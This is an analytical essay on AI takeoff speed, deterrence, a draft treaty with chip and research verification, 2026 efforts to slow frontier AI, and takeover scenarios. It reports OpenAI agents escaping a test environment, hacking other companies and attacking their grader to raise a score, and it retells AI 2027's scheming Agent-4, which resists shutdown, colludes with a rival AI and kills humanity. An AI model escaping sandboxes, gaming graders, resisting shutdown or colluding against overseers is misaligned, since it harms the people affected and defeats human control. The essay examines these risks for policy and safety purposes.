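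Public statements can add to rivals' fear. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". OpenAI has also set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. A foreign government that took both statements seriously would have a motive to act before then.

So expecting a fast takeoff can make the actual takeoff faster or slower. States that expect one may cut corners to reach it first, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggested, or they may attack each other's data centres and slow everyone down.

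Some researchers at RAND want to reduce the fear without relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, partly so that American progress is not disrupted. Greater resilience might make an attack less tempting, but it would do little to slow takeoff, and it would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

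### A treaty to stop before takeoff

To deal with the problem of time, Abecassis proposes moving the red line earlier, to something rivals can see, such as advanced chip factories or large collections of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary written at MIRI, does roughly this. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. If the treaty worked, it would mainly change when superintelligence arrives, because it aims to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research.

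The United States and China would lead the coalition and make up its first Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both paused but did nothing about other countries, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would therefore restrict sales of chips and chip-making machines to countries that stay out.

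These are the main limits, with training measured in arithmetic operations:

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | No new model may use more than this in training |
| 10²³ operations | No further training above this for models that predate the treaty |
| 10²² operations | Training above this needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| 16 H100s or equivalent | Larger clusters of chips must be in declared, monitored buildings |

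These limits are strict. By Berg and Ho's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as many operations in training as the treaty would allow. DeepSeek's V3 used three times as many as the limit. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same number of operations. Companies could keep running the models they already have, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

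### Checking the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Inspectors would then track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared building. This is feasible because few companies make the most advanced chips, the memory they use, or the machines that print the chips. Taiwan might not be able to sign, but it could accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

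The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. 16 H100s running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. This should deter most people from attempting an illegal training run on chips they don't have to declare.

Larger hidden clusters are the problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. But 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and as many as were used to train GPT-4 in about eight months. Existing stocks of chips are also hard to trace. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, 1 per cent of the chips smuggled into China would be enough for six clusters of 1,000.

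In declared buildings, inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still letting finished models run. If inspectors still couldn't tell whether chips were being used for training, the owner would have to turn them off. Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace some inspections, but secure ones are probably two to five years away.

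Checking what a finished model is being used for is harder. Slow cables would not stop an AI system from doing AI research, because that involves running the model rather than training it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could partly set this problem aside because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. That is less true now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, and the treaty becomes harder to verify as AI progresses. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can automate much of AI research, a treaty would also need more invasive controls on running models.

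### Checking the research

Limits on chips would not last without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after t years a developer could match a model that used 10²⁴ operations with only

10²⁴ / 3^t.

This falls to 10²² after 4.2 years, so developers could then train such a model without telling anyone. A single discovery can also shorten the wait. The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

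The treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general AI, on training across scattered small clusters, and on more efficient AI chips. A committee would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

This is the weakest part of the verification scheme, because inspectors can't detect ideas through heat or satellite images. They would have to watch people instead. They would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors would also check that every training run above 10²² operations used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

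Scher and colleagues think the number of researchers is manageable. They added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, which came to 2,708, and estimated a total of about 5,000 after allowing for other companies. Perhaps a few hundred of these are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large secret project, but a few people looking for an entirely new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape attention. AI systems that do research would make secret work even harder to detect, because nobody can interview all of them or offer them asylum.

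The inspection rules also have a serious gap. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence in secret, could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and having them run their own intelligence operations, which they would in effect rely on to check on each other.

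### How each scheme could fail

The treaty ultimately depends on the same threat as MAIM. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may use sabotage or military force as a last resort, and the others promise not to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will push governments towards inspections and enforceable agreements. The main difference between the proposals is that MAIM lets AI advance until it is close to doing all AI research, while the treaty stops it well before that.

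A failure of MAIM would probably be obvious. One government might misread a rival's progress and bomb a harmless project, or wait too long and see the rival complete its takeoff. The treaty could fail unnoticed if one country stopped and the other carried on in secret. But in the earlier example with r = 2, a hidden project with a hundredth of the leading company's chips would need about 140 years for the 32-fold gain at λ = 1, and about 18 years at λ = 0.5. Even imperfect inspections could therefore greatly slow a secret takeoff, unless someone discovered a method that needed far fewer chips.

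The schemes also differ in the overhang they would leave. MAIM doesn't limit ordinary data centres, so both countries could keep adding chips while they waited at the red line. After two years at the current rate of growth, they would have nine times as many. If one country then decided the other was bluffing and crossed the line, a takeoff that would have lasted 17 months at λ = 1 would last less than two, and the other might not have time to act on its threat. To prevent this, the treaty lets the Executive Council cap chip production, but either country could veto the cap.

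## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In 2026, some frontier AI companies began to ask for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development everywhere at once. By the end of November, the most concrete result was a delay of at least six weeks in training one of Anthropic's own models. Rivalry explains much of why the result fell short of the proposal, but competition between American companies seems to have mattered at least as much as competition with China.

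### From a pause to pacing

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The proposal did not commit Anthropic to pause alone, since a coordinated pause takes effect only if rivals join.

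In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

The same month, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. One signatory, the OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic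 risks.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Two things had convinced Amodei that Anthropic's precautions were not enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The OpenAI agents had also cooperated to an alarming degree, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

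He wrote that pacing meant only taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training or technical progress. So the aim had changed since June from being able to stop together to continuing more slowly.

Rivalry was only part of the reason. Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. If he is right, a slowdown is most useful once AI is capable enough to be dangerous, and a long pause before then would waste much of the time it gained.

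### Support and opposition

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, quickly endorsed the essay, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also endorsed it within hours, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. But the endorsements did not commit any company to slow down before the others.

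Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with the plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Both sides had money at stake. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and rules that are expensive to follow could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Musk, who supported the plan, also had a financial interest, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

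The most important opposition came from the US government, which, in Parekh's summary, called the alarm a hoax. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

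That reluctance blocked some agreements among American companies as well as cooperation with China. Amodei's plan needed government support for those agreements because they are legally difficult. The main obstacle is probably competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. So a president who feared losing to China could prevent American companies from slowing down together, even if they all wanted to.

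### The Washington summit and the White House accord

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. The talks were part of wider consultations on trade, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

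The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the State Council used "AI".

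Neither measure limits anyone's research. An incident channel could help after an accident, and it might stop one government from mistaking the other's rogue AI for a deliberate attack. That would make war less likely, but the channel would affect the speed of takeoff only if its warnings persuaded someone to slow down.

On 29 September, a few days after Xi left, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

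The accord nevertheless adopted part of Amodei's plan. He later wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Evaluators can tell rivals whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. The government accepted this means of checking, but the accord did not include such a promise.

### What the dialogue had produced by December

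In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involved no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

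Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after the meeting that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

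The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official version, in which Xi called for more coordination to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military decisions. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The evidence for the military agreement therefore comes from American officials' statements.

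Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the official Chinese account mentions a formal session of the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have taken its place. The military agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply with it fully while running a fully automated AI research programme at top speed.

Rivalry was visible throughout the Shenzhen meeting. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on advanced chips three days earlier. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ng reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

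### How Chinese officials approached the issue

Chinese leaders spoke more favourably than Trump about international rules for AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for shared governance rules and common technical standards. He raised human control of AI again in Washington and Shenzhen. But he did not call for slower development in any of these statements, and shared standards would not necessarily slow it.

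China's position fits its interests as the country behind. Shared rules could give it some influence over American companies and access to their safety methods, whereas a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead. Xi's concern about losing control of AI may still be sincere, since a government can fear an accident and also want to catch up.

Chinese officials could also reasonably read the American pacing plan as a request to slow down, made by people who intended to keep China behind. Amodei wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls. On the day he published his September essay, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China".

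Amodei's plan uses the controls to protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down. It does not offer to relax them in return for verified limits either, and it treats a deal with China as desirable but uncertain.

### The speed limit of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Its first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The others were the benefits of AI and a belief that AI can be built safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which implies that beating authoritarian states would not justify every risk.

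The essay proposed an American law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
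- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go into training or use without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the measure most relevant to takeoff because it directly affects the software feedback loop. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

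In the earlier example with r = 2 and λ = 1, 14-day waits would add about four weeks to a takeoff of 17 months. This assumes that each doubling of software produces a new model, so the 32-fold gain involves four waits. During each wait, the company keeps using the previous model, which does half as much research, and so loses about 7 days of progress. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add four to six months.

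The longer waits would make the most difference near the end, when progress is fastest. The last doubling would take 11 to 13 weeks instead of six and a half. Unlike a delay before takeoff, a fixed wait therefore gives people more time at the most dangerous stage. The calculation assumes that every leading company obeys the rule and that nobody relabels capability research as safety research.

Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). According to Parekh, the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security and was moving over 100 more. It also stopped general releases of new frontier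 models until it had better safeguards against misuse.

By early December, the proposals had reached these stages:

| Measure | Whose agreement it needs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development of OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI | Announced in August |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Begun |
| 14-day wait and six-week training delay | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Other American companies, with government help | No agreement |
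| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress and the president | Proposed |
| Mutual limits with China | Both governments | Talks and an incident channel, but no limits |

Only measures that a company could take alone slowed anything. They were also the smallest measures, because a company that expects its rivals to continue can't wait long without falling behind.

### Commercial and national rivalry

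Some critics think the companies could slow down far more without waiting for anybody else. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, Amodei's September essay seemed to propose slowing from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver needed to stop. Because of the 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 50 was too generous and revised it to 85. If AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

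In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the strategy behind the small steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract talented staff and other companies copy them. He concedes that leading the field also accelerates it, but thinks the influence is worth the acceleration. Mowshowitz replies that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei admits, and that racing for the lead encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence.

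The size of the leads supports the view that commercial rivalry constrains a slowdown more than rivalry with China does. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic much of its lead over OpenAI, but if all the American companies delayed that long, they could still be well ahead of China.

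AI companies also face commercial pressure not to slow down. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, less than two weeks before it announced the delay. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year without a better model.

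The critics are right that companies are free to slow down now. OpenAI stopped training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic postponed its training run without seeking China's agreement. But a single company's delay may barely change when someone first reaches superintelligence. In Gan's model of three companies, if one nearly stops, takeoff at the other two lasts about 20 months instead of 18. A company that stopped would set an example and avoid causing a disaster itself, but it would lose influence over the companies that continued.

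A law could remove this problem without China's consent, because it would bind all the American companies at once. In the example above, a legal wait would last four to six months, which fits within a lead of six to twelve, though with little to spare at the lower end. Amodei makes a similar point in the November essay. In Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise favours a longer American lead, to allow more time for managing risks, and better technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other.

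National rivalry mattered mainly because it obstructed a law requiring AI companies to slow down together. Commercial competition stops each company from slowing down alone, and fear of China gives the government a reason not to make them all slow down. Amodei treats the American lead over China as time the United States can use for safety, while Bessent treats it as a defence that American companies must preserve.

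### Whether progress slowed

The autumn's results showed no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at the time, with a score of 169. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, reached 174.

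At the earlier rate, a five-point rise would have taken just over four months. OpenAI was still developing Astra in August, so the actual rise took at most a little over three months. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied it. Because two companies reached the same level, it is less likely that one unusual model caused the jump.

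These scores are a poor test of the pacing measures, because companies had largely trained the autumn models before Amodei published his first essay. Record scores also come in jumps, so a trend based on two of them is unreliable. The scores do show that models already in preparation continued to arrive at least as fast as before.

Anthropic's delay could affect the index only when the postponed model comes out, presumably in 2027. Even then the effect would be hard to see, because six weeks of progress at 14 points a year amounts to about 1.6 points, much less than the difference between Astra and Fable 5.2.

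The index could also show a slowdown that had not happened. If Anthropic stops releasing new models to the public but keeps improving them internally, published scores may level off while AI research is still accelerating. A better test would be to measure progress inside the companies, as METR did in October when it found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If pacing works, a repeat of that assessment in 2027 should find a lower rate. Spending is another indicator. By late October, the four largest American spenders had barely changed their plans for 2026.

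### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that chips would accumulate during the pause and make the eventual takeoff faster. People would then have more time before takeoff but less time during it.

The size of the effect depends on how fast compute grows and on λ, the exponent for extra research input. This table shows how many months the 32-fold gain in software takes once research resumes. It assumes that compute triples each year during and after the pause, that r = 2, and that nobody improves the software during the pause.

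| Length of pause | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 15.1 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 6.3 |

So a one-year pause could shorten takeoff by more than half. At λ = 1, the gain would be complete 16.5 months from now instead of 10.2, and the pause would therefore delay the end of takeoff by only about six months. If researchers kept working on algorithms during the pause, takeoff could be even faster, because they would have new ideas as well as new chips.

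The pause still delays superintelligence in every case, so the objection does not show that pausing is useless. The objection matters most if safety researchers need AI systems that will not exist until takeoff begins. If they can make good use of current models, as Amodei believes, a year of research before takeoff could be worth losing several months during takeoff. Governments could also use the year to set up inspections that would take too long to arrange once takeoff had started.

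Chips might also accumulate more slowly than the table assumes. Companies buy them partly because they expect to earn money from better models, and a long pause would weaken that expectation. Construction would probably not stop altogether, because companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. A government could limit construction directly, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow a cap on chip production.

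Another answer is to resume gradually. If developers had to raise the compute they used for research in small steps, with safety tests after each one, they could not use all their accumulated compute at once. In practice, the pause would become a limit on the pace of development. Rivalry could still undermine this agreement, as it could any other, because a country or company that abandoned the limits could use its idle chips immediately.

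Anthropic's six-week delay creates very little overhang, because compute grows by only about 13 per cent in that time at the current rate, and the company can use its chips for customers and safety research while it waits. A long, weakly enforced slowdown during a building boom would be more dangerous. The September accord came with Trump's support for more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). If voluntary promises slowed research while construction continued, any company that broke them would have far more chips to accelerate with.

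## Whether rivalry decides which kind of AI takeover becomes possible

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a fictional scenario in which takeoff ends either in human extinction or with a tiny group of people controlling the world, depending on how a committee votes. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it as a prediction, not a recommendation, after about 25 tabletop exercises. Because they chose every event, the scenario is not evidence that a takeoff would go this way, but it shows in unusual detail how a race between states could affect a takeover.

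### One takeoff and two endings

In the scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. This is how fast OpenBrain's research on algorithms goes, compared with the same research without AI:

| Date in the scenario | Speed of research | Stage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Helps with coding |
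| January 2027 | 3 times | Nearly matches the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Does all the coding |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Does most of the research |
| August 2027 | 25 times | Dominates the research |
| September 2027 | 50 times | Outperforms every human researcher |

Overall progress speeds up less than research does, because about half of it comes from growth in compute, which AI does not yet accelerate. In June 2027, research at ten times the ordinary speed makes overall progress only about five times as fast. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, but a shortage of compute for experiments slows their research. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after AI takes over the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in this scenario.

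China's government begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 and gathers their chips at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. Using an insider's access, they copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. By August, China's DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. However, it has half as many chips, and its research is going at 10 times the ordinary speed, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain.

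In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is just two months behind.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. China's leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's managers ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. In 2028, each country's AI persuades its army that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both armies hand over more decisions to AI. The two AIs, both misaligned, agree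 to support each other against humans. In 2029, they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 secretly serves the interests of the two AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. The replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then gets five other American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share.

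OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence by April 2028. DeepCent felt unable to slow down and built a misaligned one. This AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space, and the two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain. In 2030, an AI-assisted coup overthrows the Chinese government, and the United States effectively leads a world government.

The vote adds only four months to takeoff. In the race ending, superintelligence comes four months after the first AI that outperforms all human researchers, compared with eight months in the slowdown ending. The extra four months are twice OpenBrain's lead, and the company can delay that long only because the president gives it other companies' chips. Fear of China is the main reason to continue in the race ending, and it also motivates the merger that makes up for the delay in the slowdown ending.

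### How 2026 compares with the scenario

The AI Futures Project has been checking its AI 2027 scenario against events. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, the group put it at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the first "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

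The forecasters' median dates have been later than the scenario's. They chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year. Soon after publication they shifted their estimates later, but they have since shifted them earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project now think very fast takeoffs are less likely, because some software improvements only help once a company has trained a new model, which takes time. They still disagree about how fast takeoff would be. According to the project, replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves with Eli Lifland's lower one increases the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

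In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the scenario, research on algorithms is three times as fast as usual in January 2027, which makes overall progress twice as fast if algorithms account for half of it. METR's estimate therefore suggests that reality may be closer to the scenario than the August grade implies, though the estimate is uncertain and covers only one company.

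The scenario was about right on China's position. Chinese models trail by about seven months, and the forecasters still consider 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. But the scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge its AI companies and make compute an overriding priority, and neither appears to have happened. The scenario dates the theft to February 2027, which is still in the future.

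The race among American companies is also closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly equal public models. This affects which kind of takeover to expect, because some kinds require one system to be far ahead of the others and some require several comparable systems.

### Takeover by one system

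Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the standard account of a sudden takeover by a single AI. A misaligned AI that is still weak has a reason to behave well, because people would stop it otherwise. It waits until it can defeat all opposition, including other AI systems, and then acts. People may see no clear warning, since an aligned system and a misaligned one that is waiting would both behave well.

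A takeover by a single AI system requires a decisive strategic advantage, so the leading system must become unstoppable before any other catches up. Bostrom thought a takeoff of days or weeks would probably produce a single leader, because a second project would hardly have time to begin before the first had finished. He expected that a takeoff of decades would probably produce several strong projects, and that one of months or years could go either way.

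The AI would also need a way to use its advantage. Stealing money or breaking into computers might be possible from inside a data centre, but disabling another country's nuclear weapons would be much harder. If its plan required factories and robots, it would have to wait for people to build them, even if it had become superintelligent within a week.

### Takeover by several systems

Several AI systems could take control by cooperating or simply by competing. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs cooperate because both want something that people would oppose, and each can do more with the other's help than by fighting. To make a deal, they must communicate in secret and trust each other to keep it. They establish that trust by jointly designing an AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else.

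Rivalry makes such a deal easier because each government gives its AI control of weapons, expecting the other to do the same, and is reluctant to believe the other's warnings. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The diplomats then suggest a set of tests, but the Chinese AI may have sabotaged them. Two rival systems could in principle expose each other's faults, but this check fails if neither government believes the other.

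*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variant of the scenario written with help from the AI Futures Project, begins with three American companies within a month of each other. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which forms an alliance with DeepCent's model in China. The American government shuts Agent-4 down, but by then its Chinese ally is more capable than any American AI. According to a reader's comment, the final treaty gives Agent-4 up to 25 per cent of the resources in space and the Chinese AI up to 50 per cent.

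In this story, a misaligned AI can escape to the Chinese project, which has plenty of chips and a government with strong reasons to keep the theft secret. An AI that escaped onto the open internet would have far less compute. But competition between American companies helps in the story, because the US government can shut down the leading model when a competitor has a nearly equal one that seems safer.

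The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a takeover that involves no conspiracy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies let AI systems manage them because companies with human managers are slower and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until people no longer understand the economy well enough to change its course. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live. Replacing one of the AI systems with a better-behaved one would achieve little, because the replacement would face the same competitive pressures.

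In another of Critch's stories, two countries let AI detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone, though neither AI seeks power. This danger requires only two armed rivals that let AI retaliate without human approval, and the AI need not be superhuman.

### Gradual loss of control

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that AI could weaken human control simply by being better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to increase wealth on paper than to give people real control over resources. At first, improving the measures also advances the real goals. As AI takes over more of the work, this becomes less true, and people lose the ability to notice or correct the difference.

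Christiano also described how a slow process could end suddenly. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence because it helped them do well in training. They would behave usefully while people could still replace them. Once society depended on them too heavily to recover from a widespread failure, they would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano thought the final breakdown would probably happen at a time of weakness, such as a conflict between states.

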